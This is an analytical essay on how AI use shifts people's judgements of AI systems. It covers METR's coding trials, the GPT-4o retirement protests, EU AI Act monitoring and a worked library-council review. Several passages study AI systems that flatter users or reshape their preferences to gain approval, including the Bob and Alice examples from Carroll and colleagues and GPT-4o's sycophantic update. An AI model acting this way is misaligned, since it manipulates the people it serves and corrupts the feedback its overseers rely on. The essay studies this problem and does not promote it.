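| Forecast beforehand | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The measured effect is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time. But the programmers believed that AI had saved them time when it had probably slowed them down, and using it for weeks hardly changed their minds. Someone who saw only the programmers' forecast and their later estimate might have trusted both because they agreed.

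The trial's result applies to tools that better ones have since replaced. Becker and colleagues also warned that AI might help more in other kinds of work, because the programmers in the trial already knew their projects extremely well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

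METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks that way. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

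For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would cut six of them to 54 minutes and the other four to 12 minutes. Using AI for everything would reduce her total from 600 minutes to 372, a saving of 38%. If she keeps those four out of the trial because she would hate to do them by hand, the trial can measure a saving of only 10%.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit for this reason. It cannot say by how much, partly because it also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off programmers who would have worked without AI for more money. Reluctance to work without AI also doesn't prove that AI makes someone faster. One of the original programmers hesitated to return because they "really" liked using AI, and the first trial showed how wrong programmers could be about their own speed.

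Adoption can also change how well people work without AI. A programmer who has used AI for two years may be out of practice and work more slowly without it than if she had never started. Taking it away for an afternoon shows how much she depends on it now. To learn whether adopting it was a good decision, we would have to compare her with the programmer she would otherwise have become. In the library example, the rebuilt desk with new staff was a poor substitute for the original for much the same reason.

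Researchers can estimate how long work done with AI would have taken without it, which avoids asking anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) did this using records of seven of its own staff working with the coding tool Claude Code, and estimated that they completed the recorded tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with the tool. It treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the real benefit, because a person who finishes some tasks ten times as fast does not usually produce ten times as much value.

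METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Looking back, the typical respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time when the programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. Both results could be right, because the two groups were mostly different people and value is not the same as speed. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

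### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Some people refuse to give up an AI system for reasons beyond productivity. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so nobody could have been attached to it before then. The model was then the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. After protests, the company brought it back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

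Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that August. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One person called it a partner in their creative business. Others objected that OpenAI had given them no choice. Some were indifferent to the claim that GPT-5 was better, including one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

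Users protested in Japanese as well as English. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who said the old model had felt like "a friend of my heart" and who had cried all morning. It also quotes an English-speaking user who thought the new version struggled with reasoning, an ordinary complaint about quality.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Yiwen Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. People's reasons for keeping GPT-4o included ways of working and relationships that had developed through long use. Wu also describes an earlier study with a similar finding, in which Marita Skjuve and colleagues followed 25 users of the companion chatbot Replika for twelve weeks and found that relationships with it generally grew gradually. Before GPT-4o's release, researchers could have asked people whether they wanted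 a warmer chatbot, but people who hadn't used GPT-4o couldn't have said whether they would miss it.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protests as grief over a lost attachment and contrasts this with a rational assessment of lost capability. A value conservative would reject the contrast, since someone can reasonably grieve for a thing while admitting that its replacement is more capable. The paper also reports a more serious worry, that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If a company can create attachment by making a model flatter its users, their attachment is poor evidence that the company should keep the model. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. But some of those who missed GPT-4o had used it to write or to run a business, and flattery doesn't account for that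 loss.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth (OpenAI, 2026). It said it had since made its newer models friendlier and better at creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage is hard to interpret. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), only paying subscribers could choose a model. If OpenAI counted all users and 5% of them were subscribers, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. The figure also excludes anyone who had already quit ChatGPT over the change. Since September 2025, ChatGPT had sometimes switched to another model during sensitive conversations, so people who chose GPT-4o did not always get it.

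The protesters don't represent users at large either. The posts Lai analyzed came from only 381 accounts, or about four posts each, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public. Such posts can show that some people formed strong attachments and what those people valued, but not what proportion of users felt the same way. Other users' silence doesn't show that they were content. To estimate that proportion, OpenAI would have needed to survey a random sample of people who had used GPT-4o, including those who had stopped.

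A small share of users attached to an old model could still matter, because 0.1% of a service with 100 million users is 100,000 people. The company might owe them notice, help moving their work, or a way to keep using the old model, even if it had good reason to stop offering that model to everyone.

Some of these remedies depend on keeping the original. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o remains available through the API, which lets programmers connect their own software to a model. But Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the version that had tracked ChatGPT, and that the newest fixed version still available dates from November 2024. A person attached to the GPT-4o of late 2025 might find that version familiar but not quite the same.

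Anthropic made a broader promise in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025. It said it would preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it would also interview the model about its development and record any preferences it expressed, though it did not promise to act on them. One of its reasons was that retiring a model harms users who value it. Preserving the weights makes it possible to restore a model later, but people who relied on it every day would still lose access in the meantime.

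### What people would want in return

Economists try to value such losses in money by asking people how much they would accept to give something up, a measure called willingness to accept. In a Wall Street Journal article in August 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported that American users of generative AI would want an average of $98 to go without it for a month. Multiplying this by 82 million users and twelve months, they estimated the tools were worth about $97 billion a year to consumers.

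The technical workers METR surveyed gave much higher figures. The typical respondent would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is $1,450 for someone who earns $5,000. METR labels this figure "willingness to accept" but describes it as a payment to keep the tools, which is usually smaller than the amount people would accept to give them up. METR also calls the evidence weak. It used an AI model to estimate respondents' salaries, and some people offered more than their whole estimated wage. Employers also receive much of the benefit of AI at work, so an employee's offer may not measure what the tools are worth. METR suggests that a future survey take the tools away from some respondents for a month, to give people a reason to answer carefully.

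A survey of willingness to pay before release would measure something different. Suppose that in 2021 a pollster had described a chatbot to an office worker, and she had offered $5 a month for it. She would have been guessing how useful it was, and none of her colleagues would have had one. By 2025 she knows what it can do and has built her work around it, and her manager expects as much work as she produces with it. If she now wants $98 to give it up for a month, we cannot conclude that her first answer was $93 too low. Part of the increase may reflect what she has learned, but part may reflect the disadvantage of being the only person in the office without it, as with the students who would have had to leave TikTok while others stayed.

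### Two effects in one average

Growing reliance and attachment make people value an AI system more, while rising standards make them judge its answers more harshly. The evidence for the two effects comes from different people in different conditions. Arena hid the models' names, which left little room for loyalty, whereas the #keep4o protesters knew which model they had lost. People answering an ordinary satisfaction survey know which product they are rating, so both effects can influence their answers.

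Suppose residents give the library's assistant an average of 7 out of 10 in its first year. By the third year it gives exactly the same answers, but residents have used better AI elsewhere, and this lowers their rating by 1.5 points. They have also come to rely on the assistant and grown fond of it, which raises the rating by 1.5:

7 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 7.

Residents would now find more of the assistant's answers unacceptable than in its first year, and they would also be more upset if the council took it away. Even so, the council could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

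## Whether reviews of deployed AI should accept the shift or correct for it

A council voting on the assistant needs more than an average rating. It must decide whether to accept residents' present opinions, which a year of use has shifted, or try to correct for the shift. The same choice arises in any post-deployment review, an assessment of an AI system in use to decide whether to keep, alter or withdraw it. Under current rules, reviewers mostly avoid the choice by comparing the system with something other than its users' opinions.

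### What current rules compare a system with

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as tools for ranking job applicants, to monitor the systems once they are in use. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), monitoring means collecting and reviewing experience of a system's use to find out whether anything needs correcting, and performance means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The provider describes that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

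The baseline is therefore largely a written specification, which doesn't change when users come to like the system. But a hiring tool can do everything its instructions describe and still treat applicants worse than the staff who used to read their forms did.

The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the dates for these rules. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and education. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the existing EU product safety laws listed in Annex I.

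According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, Article 72 began to apply to providers of many Annex I products on 2 August 2026, two years before the requirements they are supposed to monitor take effect. The Omnibus, which the European Union published in July, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue a template for monitoring plans. The template could usefully ask providers to record what their system replaced, since that evidence is hard to collect later.

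Developers of the most capable models have used another baseline, the risk that already exists. They judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do with other tools. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

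Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single decision. If people can already get a dangerous capability elsewhere, withholding one more model may prevent very little harm. The measure works less well when developers make many such decisions, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the existing risk is 100 and developers accept any release that adds no more than 5% to it, the first release can raise the risk to 105 and the second to 110.25.

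| Releases | Risk | Increase at the latest release | Increase since the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 208 | 5% | 108% |

After *n* releases the risk is 100 × 1.05ⁿ, so it has doubled by the fifteenth. If three developers took turns, each would have made only five releases and could truthfully say that none of its releases had added more than 5% to the existing risk. A limit of 10% above the original level would have blocked the second release, which would have raised the risk to 110.25.

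OpenAI's 2025 framework also used this kind of fixed baseline. It judged whether a model could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon by comparison with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline becomes harder to measure over time, because testers need volunteers who can work as people did in 2021. It also no longer reflects what would happen if the developer withheld the model. A developer could report both the increase since the last release and the increase since a fixed date, because they measure different things.

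People can reset a baseline without any written rule. If residents compare each year's library assistant with the previous year's and accept a loss of 2 points each time, the service can get 10 points worse in five years without anyone objecting.

### The case for accepting the shift

Suppose the council ignores present ratings and follows the wishes residents expressed at the public meeting. A woman who now uses the assistant every week to write to her son's hospital would lose it because of a fear she had before she tried it. The loss would harm her now without benefiting her earlier self. Few people think that someone of forty should have to live by what they wanted at twenty.

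She has also seen the service she is judging, whereas residents at the meeting had only the supplier's brochure. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes some confident predictions that proved too simple, such as the claim that online recommendations would trap people in echo chambers. A technology's effects depend partly on the institutions that adopt it and the uses people find for it, both of which are hard to foresee.

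The residents' earlier opinion was not neutral either, because they had used the desk for thirty years. If a year of using the assistant makes their judgment of it unreliable, their judgment of the desk should have been unreliable too. A council that corrects only the later opinion treats the earlier one as more reliable without good reason.

### The case for correcting it

Someone who wants to correct the ratings can accept that last argument and apply it to both dates. Residents may have overrated the desk then and may overrate the assistant now, and the council should allow for both errors. The second is harder to notice because the desk no longer operates. Before the vote, anyone who doubted a neighbour's praise of the desk could walk in and ask a question, but residents can't check a faulty memory or a rationalisation that way now.

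Later knowledge can also mislead, because a warning that people acted on may look mistaken. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of algorithms that discriminate against minorities, which have so far done less harm than the early research might have led people to fear. It gives much of the credit to the researchers, who exposed the biases, proposed remedies and argued against using systems that nobody could repair. Suppose the council added a check on planning advice because residents feared that the assistant would invent rules. A year of accurate advice would not show that their fear was unfounded.

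A survey of users also omits many of the people who lost out from the change. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, use the example of a publicly owned rail company that plans to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs with AI. Recruiters using the system could report that it saved them time. An applicant it wrongly ranked near the bottom might never learn why no one called. Holmes and his co-authors suggest asking who consistently benefits from such a system and who takes on new risks.

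A defender of present opinion can reply that this is a fault in the sample, and that the council should also find and ask the people who left but has no reason to discount what users say. The defender can also argue that a general suspicion of rationalisation would discredit almost any opinion people hold about their own circumstances, so the council needs evidence that these residents are rationalising. Both replies are fair, but they don't help if the system has changed what its users want, because even a complete and honest survey would then measure the system's influence along with its quality.

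### Systems that change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers often train an AI system to maximise a reward function, which scores each action the system might take. The usual methods assume that a person's reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on her state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so she may score the same action differently before and after the system has influenced her.

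In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, his running total is

−100, 0, 100, 200, and so on.

A system that plans at least three steps ahead and scores each step by what Bob wants at the time will therefore convert him, even if no engineer intends it. Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems trained to collect clicks over a long period have much the same objective.

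Judging the system by Bob's final preferences makes matters worse, because after a single exposure the converted Bob looks back on it and approves. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse her if she ever orders unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied. A review based only on her present opinion would give the assistant the highest rating, although she would have been horrified by this outcome at the start.

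Carroll and colleagues compare the standard way of training chatbots to this case because people rate the answers after reading them. A model can get high ratings by being right, but also by flattering the raters or sounding authoritative.

Holding the system to what the person wanted at the start can trap her in preferences she would have outgrown, even though it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who has unhealthy habits of thought and approves of them when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot may go on encouraging those habits even though Charlie would later have questioned them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will act to keep him one, and will convert him again if he changes his mind.

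A system that follows someone's initial preferences can also change that person for the worse. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him until he becomes a poet and hates it. His initial preferences still imply that the assistant should keep encouraging him, however miserable he is.

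Choosing when to review a system does not solve the problem either. Clickbait gets a user's attention at once but makes her trust the recommendations less later, so reviewers could approve a system after a week that they would condemn after a year. Bob, by contrast, objects at first and approves later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, and all of them have flaws. One scores the system by the preferences people would have had without it. This allows for ordinary growing up, but it gives a teacher or therapist no credit for improving on what would have happened anyway, and nobody can observe those preferences directly. Another approves a system only if every version of the person that could result would rate it at least as highly as having no system:

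expected score under θ with the system ≥ expected score under θ without it, for every θ.

A system that passes is no worse than having no system, by the standards of any of these selves. But in Bob's case, the only system that passes is one that always leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that this test may often be too cautious to use.

The standard in a review also depends on what counts as having no system. At the public meeting, it meant keeping the desk, which residents preferred, so they would have vetoed the assistant. A year later, removing the assistant is the change, and if the council gives every self a veto over changes, today's residents will veto the removal. A rule intended to protect people from unwanted influence would then protect whichever service was already in place.

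These examples are simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that we know exactly how each person's preferences would change. The examples prove that each standard can fail, but they don't show that real systems often convert people like Bob. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story without changing the mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. If we keep Bob's numbers but replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, the influence no longer seems sinister. To tell the two kinds of case apart, we have to know what the person came to want and how they came to want it.

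### A worked review of the library

The library council can at least find out how much of the shift needs explaining. In this invented review, people rate each service's answers from 0 to 100. Before closing the desk, the council archived 200 of the librarians' answers and asked residents to rate them and to predict how they would rate the assistant's answers.

A year later, residents who use the assistant rate it and say from memory how good the desk was. They also rate the 200 archived answers again. Finally, the council recruits newcomers who have used neither service, and they rate answers from both without knowing which service gave each one.

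| Who gives the ratings | Desk | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents before the change | 70 | 60 (forecast) |
| Users a year later | 60 (from memory) | 75 |
| Users a year later, rating the archive | 62 | not included |
| Newcomers, rating both blind | 62 | 65 |

Before the change, residents put the assistant 10 points behind the desk. A year later, users put it 15 points ahead, so the gap has moved by 25 points.

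The archived answers are a frozen reference, an unchanged item that people rate again later to show whether their standard has moved. Ratings of those answers fell from 70 to 62, so residents' standard has risen by 8 points. Voters on Chatbot Arena similarly became harsher towards unchanged models. Unlike the then-test, an archive does not depend on anyone's memory of the old service.

The council can now divide up the 25 points:

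- Residents forecast 60 for the assistant, which is 60 − 8 = 52 by today's standard. Newcomers give it 65, so it performs 65 − 52 = 13 points better than forecast.
- Users remember the desk as a 60 but give its actual answers 62, so misremembering accounts for 2 points.
- Users give the assistant 75 and newcomers give it 65, so 10 points appear only among users.

These add up to 25 (13 + 2 + 10). The higher standard doesn't affect the total because it lowers both services' scores by 8. The figures also account for the 15-point rise in the assistant's own rating between the forecast and the later survey (−8 + 13 + 10 = 15).

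This division rests on two assumptions. The first is that the standard rose by the same amount for both services. Residents may have become stricter about missing detail, a common fault at the desk, but no stricter about clumsy wording, the assistant's main fault. The second is that newcomers resemble users in every relevant way except experience. Both groups give the desk 62, which offers some support for this assumption, but newcomers might be younger and more tolerant of text that sounds machine-made. The table shows how the division would change if either assumption were wrong.

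| Assumption | Better than forecast | Misremembering | Uneven rise in standard | Only among users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both assumptions hold | 13 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Standard rose by 8 for the desk but only 4 for the assistant | 9 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Newcomers are 5 points too generous to the assistant | 8 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The result could also be too high if it leaves out people who have stopped using the library. Suppose one in five residents has given up on the assistant and would rate it 50. The average for everyone is then 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70, so experience has added 5 points across the town, not 10.

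The archive also preserves only the text of the answers. A newcomer reading them doesn't experience the pleasure of talking to a librarian or the convenience of being able to ask at midnight. Some of the 10 points may therefore reflect real advantages that only a user would notice. Others may come from skill, since people who have used the assistant for a year know how to phrase a question. The council should look for these explanations before attributing all 10 points to attachment.

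### Whether to count the ten points

Suppose the council has done that and still has 10 points left. If it counts none of them, the assistant leads by the newcomers' 3 points. If it counts them all, the lead is 13. More generally,

lead = 3 + 10*w*,

where *w* is the share of the 10 points that the council counts, from 0 to 1. In this case the assistant leads whatever the share. But if newcomers had given it 57 and users 67, the lead would be −5 + 10*w*, and the assistant would win only if the council counted more than half.

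Collecting more ratings cannot determine *w*. Two councillors could agree on every number in the review and still disagree about *w*, because one thinks growing attached to the assistant is part of the good it has done and the other thinks the attachment distorts people's judgement of that good. To make progress, they have to find out what people have become attached to and how that happened.

Users can explain what they would lose. A member of the Sunday group would name her friends there, and most of us would agree that friendships matter. Someone else may say he would miss the assistant calling all his questions brilliant. The council should not be cruel about that, but the compliments are little reason to keep the service.

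The councillors should also ask whether someone designed the assistant to secure their approval. A supplier that trains it on users' ratings may teach it to flatter without meaning to, as the example of Alice suggests. The council could randomly give half the users a version with the same facts but no compliments. If their ratings fell from 75 to 69 while they solved just as many of their problems, 6 of the 10 points would come from the compliments.

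Approval can be good evidence of a product's quality even if the product was designed to be liked. A furniture maker wants people to like her chairs, and they do because the chairs are comfortable, which is what they wanted from a chair. One way to test the assistant is to tell users how the supplier produced the quality they like. A person who prefers short answers will probably still prefer them after learning that the supplier shortened them to raise its ratings. Someone who took the assistant's compliments on his questions as an honest opinion may feel cheated.

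For a different kind of evidence, the council could ask volunteers to give up the assistant for a month and use a temporary desk instead, much as researchers paid people to leave Facebook. If most of them no longer missed it by the end, habit probably explained much of their attachment. But people also get over losing things that mattered to them, so the assistant may have been good even if the attachment faded within a month. If the attachment lasted, it could still be hard to tell whether the volunteers loved the assistant or depended on it.

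It helps to measure what people can do during the break. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an AI system's utility as the change it makes to a person's ability to achieve her goals. Her ability with the system can be compared either with what she could do before she first used it or with what she can do now without it. Suppose a resident used to find the right council office by herself in 6 cases out of 10. With an AI assistant she finds it in 8, but after a year of relying on the assistant she finds it in only 4 on her own.

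| Comparison | Calculation | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With her unaided ability now | 8 − 4 | 4 |
| With her unaided ability before | 8 − 6 | 2 |

Half of the apparent gain in the first row comes from the skill she has lost. The more skill users lose, the better the assistant looks in that comparison, and the more reluctant they will be to give it up. Mondal and Bhardwaj use the first comparison to measure immediate help. To measure lasting effects, they compare her with how she was before, and her unaided score has fallen by 2.

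Even if the attachment passes all these tests, the assistant may harm people other than those who enjoy it. Suppose 900 users each gain 10 points and 100 Polish speakers, whom the assistant often sends to the wrong office, each lose 40. The average is still a gain of 5. Mondal and Bhardwaj warn that combining such results into one score is a way of concealing harm, and they propose reporting them separately for each group. The council would then have to decide whether the 900 can justify their gain to the 100, a question of fairness that remains even if all 900 have excellent reasons for their attachment to the assistant.

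### What the answers mean for each decision

The answers matter in different ways when deciding whether to make a change, whether it was right to make it, and whether to undo it. In a vote on keeping the assistant, friendships and useful routines count fully because people would lose them, but flattery should count for little. The archive shows how good the old librarians were, but a rebuilt desk with new staff might score only 55. Newcomers could rate a few weeks of its work before the vote.

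The council could also choose something between keeping the assistant and scrapping it, such as removing the compliments, correcting its answers in Polish and employing a librarian for two mornings a week. The AI Act, in the definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces, distinguishes between recalling a system and withdrawing it. A recall takes the system back from organisations that have it or disables it, while a withdrawal stops it from reaching others. Current users' attachment is a reason not to recall a system, but it doesn't justify letting more people become attached. A company could therefore close a model like GPT-4o to new users while letting existing users keep their access.

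The 10 points barely matter in judging the original decision, because the attachment formed only after the vote. The 13 points are more relevant, but the council did not know about them. It had only a forecast that put the assistant 10 points behind. If cost was not the reason for the plan, the council took a gamble that narrowly succeeded, by 3 points on the newcomers' ratings. A trial at one branch could have revealed most of the 13 points before anyone lost the desk, so residents can approve of the result and still criticise the council for not running one.

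Suppose the council proposes to replace the children's librarian with another AI system, and parents predict it will be 10 points worse. Last time, residents underestimated the assistant by 13 points, which is some reason to think the parents are too pessimistic. But that is only one case, and helping a six-year-old choose a book is very different from explaining a planning rule. The council should count the attachment children already have to their librarian, but it should not add another 10 points for the attachment families may form to the new system.

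It should also compare the new system with both the librarian's work and the assistant that residents now accept. Otherwise each replacement will only have to be nearly as good as the last, and the library will repeat the pattern of the 5% releases.

Much of this depends on what the council does before the change. Holmes and colleagues recommend that the people a system will affect help define success and harm, which gives later evaluations a stable reference point. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) connects such definitions to a plan for continued monitoring. In its example, a school worries that teachers and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot. Evaluators first define this as teachers and pupils leaving their own decisions and judgements to the chatbot. They then decide what behaviour would reveal it, such as teachers checking the chatbot's material less carefully, and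 keep watching for changes after the first evaluation. Such behaviour may reveal reliance that teachers no longer notice in themselves.

Fixed criteria could trap the council as initial preferences trapped Charlie. Parents might at first care mainly about how many books their children borrow and later decide that finishing them matters more. The council should let them change the criteria, but it should record why and, for a while, report results under both the old and new criteria. Holmes and colleagues note that comparing records from successive rounds shows how criteria have developed. If the new system does well only under the new criteria, the council can check whether parents changed them for a reason they can explain or because the system happened to be good at something else.

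The council could also keep the children's librarian at one branch for the first two years. That would cost a salary, but families could still compare the two services directly, and the council would still have an experienced librarian if it decided to go back.
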